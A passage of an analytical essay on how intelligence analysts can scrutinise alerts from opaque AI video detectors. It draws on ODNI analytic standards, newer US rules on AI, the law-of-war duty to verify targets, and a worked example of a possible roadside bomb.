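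Agencies could supply some of the missing feedback by filming staged bomb-laying and ordinary road repairs, mixing the clips into the analysts' normal work, and giving the answers at the end of each shift. They could repeat this whenever the developers changed the network. Analysts would learn how it handled the staged cases, including some of its blind spots, but not how it would handle tactics nobody had thought to stage. Without at least this much practice, it would be unfair to hold an analyst responsible for the system's mistakes as a handler is for a dog's.

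## What can an analyst still question before acting?

An analyst who doesn't yet know how a network tends to behave must still decide what to do about an alert. Nobody can tell her why the network raised it, but she can ask what data the network was trained on, how often it raises similar alerts, and what else could explain what the video shows. Professional rules already require her to do much of this.

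### What the standards require

American analysts work under directives from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the country's intelligence agencies. Directive 203, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), requires analysis to be objective, politically independent, timely and based on all available sources. It also sets nine standards for tradecraft, the methods analysts use. Analysts must describe the quality of their sources and methods, explain uncertainty, separate information from assumptions and judgements, and assess other plausible explanations. For sourcing, Directive 203 refers them to Directive 206, under which they attach descriptors to their sources. These can cover a source's access, motives and possible bias, and whether old information is still current, which would have been useful at Minab.

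The eight Common Analytical Standards require British analysts' work to be independent, clear, comprehensive, auditable, relevant, rigorous, objective and timely. The office that maintains the standards grew out of the Butler Review of the faulty intelligence on Iraq's weapons, as Hughes, Carter and colleagues explain in *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (2024).

The American standards remain in force. The official page *IC Analytic Standards* records that the director reapproved Directive 203 in June 2023, and the Federation of American Scientists' list, *Intelligence Community Directives*, included both directives in 2026.

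An opaque alert meets these demands only in part.

| Demand | What the analyst can write | What she cannot write |
|---|---|---|
| Describe sources and methods | The sensor, the model and the date of the footage | Which part of the footage produced the score |
| Explain uncertainty | How often earlier alerts proved right, if anyone checked | Whether tonight's clip is of a kind the network gets wrong |
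| Separate information from judgement | What the video shows | How much of the score repeats the opinions of the people who labelled the training clips |
| Assess alternatives | The innocent explanations she has thought of | Whether the network's training taught it to tell them apart |
| Make the work auditable | The model version, the input and the threshold | Reasoning that a colleague could retrace |

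But the standards apply to the finished report, not to everything that prompted it. If the analyst used the alert only to decide where to look, and then found evidence she can describe, she can meet them all. She cannot meet them if her conclusion depends on the alert itself. Linda Weissgold, a former head of analysis at the CIA who once briefed President George W. Bush, told Breaking Defense that she could not imagine answering a president's question with "the black box just told me so". She also said the agencies already used AI to alert analysts to events while they were away from their desks, and she had no objection to that.

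### Why 0.87 does not mean "very likely"

Directive 203 gives analysts fixed terms for likelihood. "Unlikely" means 20 to 45 per cent, and "very likely" means 80 to 95 per cent. When threats are as rare as in the earlier example, a clip with a score of 0.87 has about a 1 in 1,500 chance of showing a bomb, which is below the scale's minimum of 1 per cent. A hurried analyst might see the 0.87 and write that a bomb is "very likely".

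The directive also separates likelihood, which is how probable an event is, from confidence, which is how well the evidence and logic support the judgement. American analysts must not state both in the same sentence, so "they probably buried a device, with moderate confidence" must be split into two. A network's score does not express confidence in this sense either, because it does not measure whether the footage was good enough to support a judgement.

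### Newer rules on AI

In January 2025, American intelligence agencies received Directive 505, ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Under the directive, staff remain accountable for analysis that uses AI and must be able to "review, challenge, and reject or replace" the AI's findings when appropriate. Agencies must register their models, audit them and watch for unexpected changes in performance. The directive also calls for minimum standards for documenting training data.

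These provisions could help an analyst by giving her access to the developers' records, but they do not require anyone to give the reasons for an alert. A right to reject an output is also of limited use if she has no basis for deciding when to reject one.

The directive's impact assessments and risk management framework rely on a memorandum that President Biden signed in 2024. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, rescinded that memorandum and its associated guidance. It ordered a new AI governance policy within 90 days (by 3 September) and standard testing methods within 120 days (by 3 October). Agency heads must then bring their own rules into line. The directive's provisions on registering models and rejecting outputs do not depend on the rescinded memorandum, but agencies may still revise them.

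The new memorandum requires AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and defines each term. Controllability, for example, is the ability to monitor and correct a system. A network could meet all four definitions even if no one could explain any of its alerts. In effect, the White House has sided with those who think testing and control can justify relying on an opaque system.

### The duty to verify a target

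If an alert may lead to an attack, the law of war also requires verifying the target, and no agency can waive that duty. Article 57 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions (1977) requires people who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. "Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances at the time. The United States has not joined the protocol, but its military manual also requires feasible precautions.

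The commander has a duty to do everything feasible to verify a target, and usually has to rely on analysts to carry it out. Neither has to explain the network, because they could verify a target thoroughly with other evidence without learning why the software picked it. But if they could take another look and rely on the score instead, they have not done everything feasible, however good the network's record is.

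How much verification is feasible depends heavily on time. A unit under fire may have seconds, whereas planners can watch a fixed building for weeks. Software that cuts hours of work to minutes should make more verification feasible, since staff could use the saved time for checking. A headquarters that uses all of that time to find more targets has a weak claim that more checking was not feasible.

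The International Committee of the Red Cross accepts that decision-support systems could help commanders protect civilians by giving them more information sooner. It also warns that relying too heavily on the output could lead to worse decisions and violations of the law. It holds that these systems should support human judgement, not replace it. Few armed forces would publicly disagree, but a person who approves a name in 20 seconds has still formally made the decision, so applying the principle requires some measure of how much judgement that person used.

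### What senior officials would accept

Hughes and her colleagues at the Alan Turing Institute studied how British officials respond to intelligence derived from AI. The Joint Intelligence Organisation and GCHQ commissioned the work, which ran from June 2023 to January 2024. Thirty analysts, assessment staff and other officials took part in interviews and focus groups. Sixteen senior officials then worked through a fictional election security crisis in which some of the intelligence supposedly came from a machine-learning classifier.

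The officials had more confidence in AI's ability to identify events than in its ability to establish causes. They thought its output could start an investigation or show where to collect more information, but could not by itself justify high-stakes action. They wanted corroboration from sources whose workings people could interpret. Hughes and colleagues report that every participant was uncomfortable with the uncertainty of models that nobody could interpret, and that the group scrutinized AI-derived intelligence much more than it normally would other sources.

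This preference for events over causes is sensible, and it suits the limits of a network trained on associations. But it protects officials less than it appears to, because some alerts, such as "suspicious gathering", are interpretations presented as events.

The officials' caution is also hard to reconcile with the experiments in which people gave up correct answers because a machine disagreed, but the conditions were very different. The officials discussed the case as a group with a technical expert in the room, and they knew that researchers were watching, which Hughes and colleagues acknowledge may have changed their behaviour. Nobody compared their decisions with a right answer. The researchers also expect officials to ask for less assurance as AI becomes familiar. If they are right, some of the caution came from novelty and will fade whether or not the systems improve.

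Knowledge varied widely within the group. Officials with technical expertise led the discussion, and others dropped out of parts of it. One of them said afterwards, "I just didn't feel confident enough to make a decision". Hughes and colleagues therefore recommend reports anybody can understand, technical details on request, and short expert briefings before major decisions.

They also propose that analysts reduce a model's technical measures to its accuracy and its past consistency, then combine the two into one rating of "statistical confidence". A minister could use such a rating, but it leaves out what the analyst most needs to know, which is the kind of mistake the model makes. Two detectors might both be 90 per cent accurate and equally consistent, while one mistakes farmers for bombers and the other fails in rain. An analyst who receives an alert on a dry night in farming country needs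 to know which detector raised it, because the first is more likely to be wrong in those conditions.

The study covers strategic decisions by ministers and senior civil servants and expressly excludes tactical ones. A minister can ask for a briefing the next morning, which an officer watching a vehicle on a screen often cannot do. Hughes and colleagues argue that ignoring an AI tool that finds what people miss would breach the British standards' requirement to be comprehensive. But checking the tool's output by hand may use up the time it saved.

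### Questioning one alert

Suppose that at 03:05 an analyst receives an alert reading "possible device emplacement", with a score of 0.91. A van has stopped on the same stretch of road on four of the past nine nights, for between six and eleven minutes each time. The video shows a figure beside a culvert, a drain that runs under the road, but not what the figure is doing. A supply convoy will use the road at 07:00. (All the figures in this example are invented.)

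She should ask what the developers labelled as a threat. The score measures resemblance to real attacks if the positive examples were clips of places where search teams later dug up bombs, but resemblance to annotators' suspicions if they marked any stop that looked wrong to them. She should also find out whether the network was trained on repeated visits. It may have scored only tonight's stop while a separate rule counted the earlier ones. If so, the repetition that makes the alert look alarming did not affect the 0.91 score.

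Next she needs to know how many alerts this threshold produces. Suppose the log shows about 40 a night in the district, and that in the past month search teams visited 30 of the sites and found bombs at two. That rate of one in 15 is a far better starting point than 0.91, but it is rough. Two finds in 30 searches are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1 to 22 per cent, and the teams probably chose the most worrying sites.

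Then she can list other activities that would look the same from the air. Farmers who share an irrigation channel often take turns drawing water, some at night, and a farmer whose turn came every second or third night would stop by the culvert just as this van does. In a valley with poor mobile coverage, drivers may stop at the one place where a phone works. A smuggler might be meeting a buyer. The repeated stops fit each of these explanations about as well as they fit a bomb, so they hardly help her choose between them.

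She needs evidence that the explanations predict differently. A driver looking for a signal would stay near the cab. A farmer would leave water in the ditch, and other farmers' vehicles would appear on the nights between. Somebody burying a bomb would leave freshly turned earth, though so might a farmer clearing the channel. Suppose that bombers leave such a mark in 70 per cent of cases and the innocent visitors in 10 per cent. If a second drone pass shows turned earth, the odds of a bomb rise sevenfold:

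(1 to 14) × (0.70 / 0.10) = 7 to 14, or 1 to 2

The chance of a bomb goes from one in 15 to one in three.

This holds only if the turned earth is new evidence. The network may already have responded to it. If so, most of the sites in the log had turned earth, and the chance is still close to one in 15. The analyst cannot find out by looking inside the network, but she can ask the search teams how many of the 28 sites without bombs also had turned earth. If most of them did, the turned earth is little evidence of a bomb. She can make this check without knowing how the network works, because it needs only the network's past alerts and what people found on the ground.

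An informant's report raises the same problem. Suppose an informant has said that strangers are working near the culvert at night. The analyst can ask his handler when the informant reported this, whether he saw the strangers himself, and whether anyone had asked him about the culvert first. If a patrol questioned him because of last week's alert, the patrol's questions may have suggested his answer. If his report went into the system before tonight, it may have helped produce the alert it now seems to confirm.

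Before looking further, she should write down what would change her mind. Directive 203 asks analysts to identify such indicators where appropriate. If an image from before the van's first visit showed the same patch of earth, that would be strong evidence against a bomb. A search that found only a cleared ditch would rule out a device at that spot, but the driver might still have been choosing a place for one. If she cannot think of any observation that would count against the alert, its label may be too vague to test.

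The time an analyst has depends on the action she is considering. She has less than four hours because of the convoy, but its commander could delay it, reroute it or have engineers search the culvert first. None of these would seriously harm an innocent farmer, so a one-in-three chance is ample reason to take one of them. The convoy's timetable does not justify attacking the van, because holding the convoy removes the immediate danger and a drone could follow the driver home.

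| Question | Where the answer lies | What may remain unknown |
|---|---|---|
| What did training label as a threat? | The developer's records | Which features the network learned from those labels |
| How many alerts does this threshold produce, and how many were right? | The system's logs and the search teams' reports | What happened at the sites nobody searched, and which threats raised no alert |
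| What innocent activity looks the same? | Ordinary tradecraft | Explanations that nobody has thought of |
| Is the second source independent? | Ordinary tradecraft for the informant; the system's records for what went into it | How much the shared evidence affected the score |
| What would refute the alert? | Ordinary tradecraft | The driver's intention, if a search finds nothing |
| How much time is there? | The commander | Whether the van will return |
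| Why did this van score 0.91? | Nobody can reliably say | The grounds themselves |

Ordinary tradecraft, which an analyst could also use on a tip from a human watcher, covers much of the list. She can now write a report that meets the American standards. She would state that a van stopped by the culvert on four nights, that the earth there is freshly turned and that a network flagged the stops. She would judge a bomb "unlikely", the directive's word for a chance of one in three, and name irrigation work as the main alternative. In a separate sentence she would say that her confidence is low because no footage shows what the figure did. A commander may be surprised to read "unlikely" in a report that leads him to stop a convoy, so she should explain that even a one in three chance of a bomb is high.

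### Secrecy around an opaque system

The analyst needs the developer's records and the logs for some of these answers, but secrecy may keep her from seeing them. The legal scholar Ashley Deeks calls the use of AI in national security a "double black box". The inner box is the algorithm, because even its users cannot see how it reaches its results. The outer box is the secrecy of national security work, which keeps the public, the courts and much of Congress from seeing how officials use the algorithm. An outsider who wants to know whether an agency relied too much on a score faces both obstacles.

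Deeks is mainly concerned with democratic oversight, but a similar problem can arise inside an agency. A contractor's engineer may know how annotators labelled the training clips but never learn what the search teams dug up, while the search teams may never learn how the clips were labelled. There may then be nobody who can compare the labels with the results, even though the agency holds both.

ODNI tries to limit this by opening the register of models to staff across the intelligence agencies, but agencies can keep exempt entries in separate registers. Agencies must also keep data traceable from input to output, but only "to the maximum extent practicable". They may have good reasons for each exception, but the exceptions are likely to cover the most sensitive systems, whose alerts may have the most serious consequences.

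### Reports that no person wrote

An alert is even harder to question if no analyst reviews it before it reaches the reader. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) describes a report produced that way, though Defense One quotes the agency's deputy director, Michael Ellis, only as saying that the CIA had used AI to generate one. The two accounts differ on whether anyone checked the text before it went out. Ellis also expects that within a decade officers will manage teams of AI agents and treat AI as an "autonomous mission partner".

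Under Directive 505, agencies should notify recipients, for instance with a watermark, when AI produced or substantially influenced the data. Agencies can omit the notice for operational or security reasons. NGA already puts a notice on its "machine-generated GEOINT", and software fills in the details from information about each product. NGA declined to show Breaking Defense the template or the full wording, so outsiders cannot judge how informative the notice is.

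Hughes and colleagues would require less labelling. Their participants worried that details about a tool could lead ministers to give it too much weight, and saw no need to mention AI where it played a minor part. Readers will stop noticing a label that appears on every report, but leaving analysts to decide when AI mattered requires them to know how much it influenced them. A label is most useful if it tells the reader whom to ask. A minister who reads that a machine interpreted an image may want to know what else the image could show, and if no analyst has handled the report, there may be nobody ready to answer.

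Software could also check a report's form without checking its substance. Ellis's planned "coworkers" will compare drafts with tradecraft standards. A program can easily confirm that a draft uses an approved word for likelihood and lists an alternative explanation, but it is much harder to tell whether the analyst seriously considered that alternative.

### Pressure to move quickly

Managers who want fast results can also appeal to the standards, because timeliness is one of them. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief argues that analysis is useless if it arrives too late, but acknowledges that stressing speed and relevance will conflict with rigour. In DiMolfetta's report, CIA director John Ratcliffe says of new technology, "We have to move fast. We have to be aggressive."

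Commentators disagree about how far the June memorandum adds to this pressure. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a shift from caution first to adoption first. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right*, Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, argues that the memorandum requires both speed and safeguards. Its demand for testing supports Nguyen's view. But it also tells agencies to make the most advanced models available "without delay", and an office can measure how quickly it adopted a model more easily than how carefully its analysts questioned one.

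Ratcliffe's approach includes correcting course when something goes wrong, and agencies do sometimes correct finished work. In February the CIA (2026) announced that it would retract or substantially revise 19 reports from the past decade that fell short of its tradecraft standards. The stated failing, a lack of political independence, was unrelated to AI. Such corrections can repair the written record years later, but they cannot help a driver who has already been arrested or killed.

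### Proposals for new tradecraft

In a June 2026 article, Debora Pfaff, a researcher at the National Intelligence University, warned about analysts giving AI too much weight and made five proposals. She wants analysts to mark which parts of a product came from AI and describe the prompts they used. She would strengthen the methods that force people to consider dissent and alternatives, use several AI models alongside human judgement, and train analysts in what AI gets wrong. She also calls for logs and reviews to establish when AI contributed to a mistaken assessment.

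Marking AI's contribution is harder when the model suggested how to frame the question than when it drafted a paragraph, and Pfaff herself argues that generative AI shapes analysts' thinking at that early stage. An analyst may honestly mark a conclusion as her own although she would never have reached it without the model's first list of possibilities. A video detector has no prompts to record, so its record should include the model version, the threshold and the footage. The Cipher Brief's article proposes a similar record that also includes the reasons for choosing a particular model.

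Using several models helps only if their errors differ. Teaching analysts about AI is reasonable, but the evidence for it is weak, since the cadets' knowledge of AI did not predict whether they would resist wrong advice. Requiring analysts to consider other explanations suits the van example, where asking what else could explain the stops led to the irrigation rota. Under time pressure, though, an analyst may list an alternative and move on without seriously considering it.

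Logs and reviews are probably the most valuable of Pfaff's five proposals, none of which she has tested. They would produce the kind of record that let the analyst start from one in 15 instead of 0.91. They will not work if agencies review only known disasters, so reviewers would also need to examine a random sample of alerts, including those that analysts dismissed.

She also raises a concern that affects all of them. Junior analysts learn judgement partly by arguing over drafts with experienced colleagues, and they may do less of this if a model writes the draft. An agency could then have excellent rules for questioning alerts but fewer people able to think of explanations like the irrigation rota.

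### Accrediting the system beforehand

Much of the questioning could happen before an alert reaches an analyst. Hughes and colleagues found that the British government had no agreed minimum technical standards for AI in intelligence work. They recommend a formal programme to set requirements for robustness, security and transparency, and to record each model's known biases. Individual agencies would then approve a system for a particular problem.

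NGA has started something similar for models that analyse imagery. Its pilot evaluates how a programme develops and tests its models, according to Defense Daily's *NGA Launches Accreditation Pilot for AI Models*. In GovCIO Media's *NGA Goes Big on Data Labeling Amid AI Development*, Whitworth said he wanted everyone to apply the same standards to accuracy, location errors and especially "distinction", the duty to tell combatants from civilians. He told SpaceNews that targeting is among the hardest things the agency does.

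Unlike an analyst on shift, an accreditor can spend weeks on one model and demand the developer's records. She may also hold clearances that the analyst lacks. If she required a one-page summary of each model, the analyst could answer several questions about it in a minute. The page would state what counted as a threat in training, where the developers tested the model, what it tends to confuse and how many alerts each threshold produces.

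However, accreditation applies to a model and a purpose, so it cannot establish whether tonight's van is carrying a bomb. It also has the same limits as the testing it relies on, and developers can retrain a network faster than an office can re-examine it. Analysts may even check a system less if it is accredited, as the cadets relied more on advisers described as well tested. An accreditor could reduce that risk by attaching conditions to her approval. For example, she might approve a detector for directing searches and rerouting convoys but not for nominating people to attack, and have the software print that restriction on every alert.
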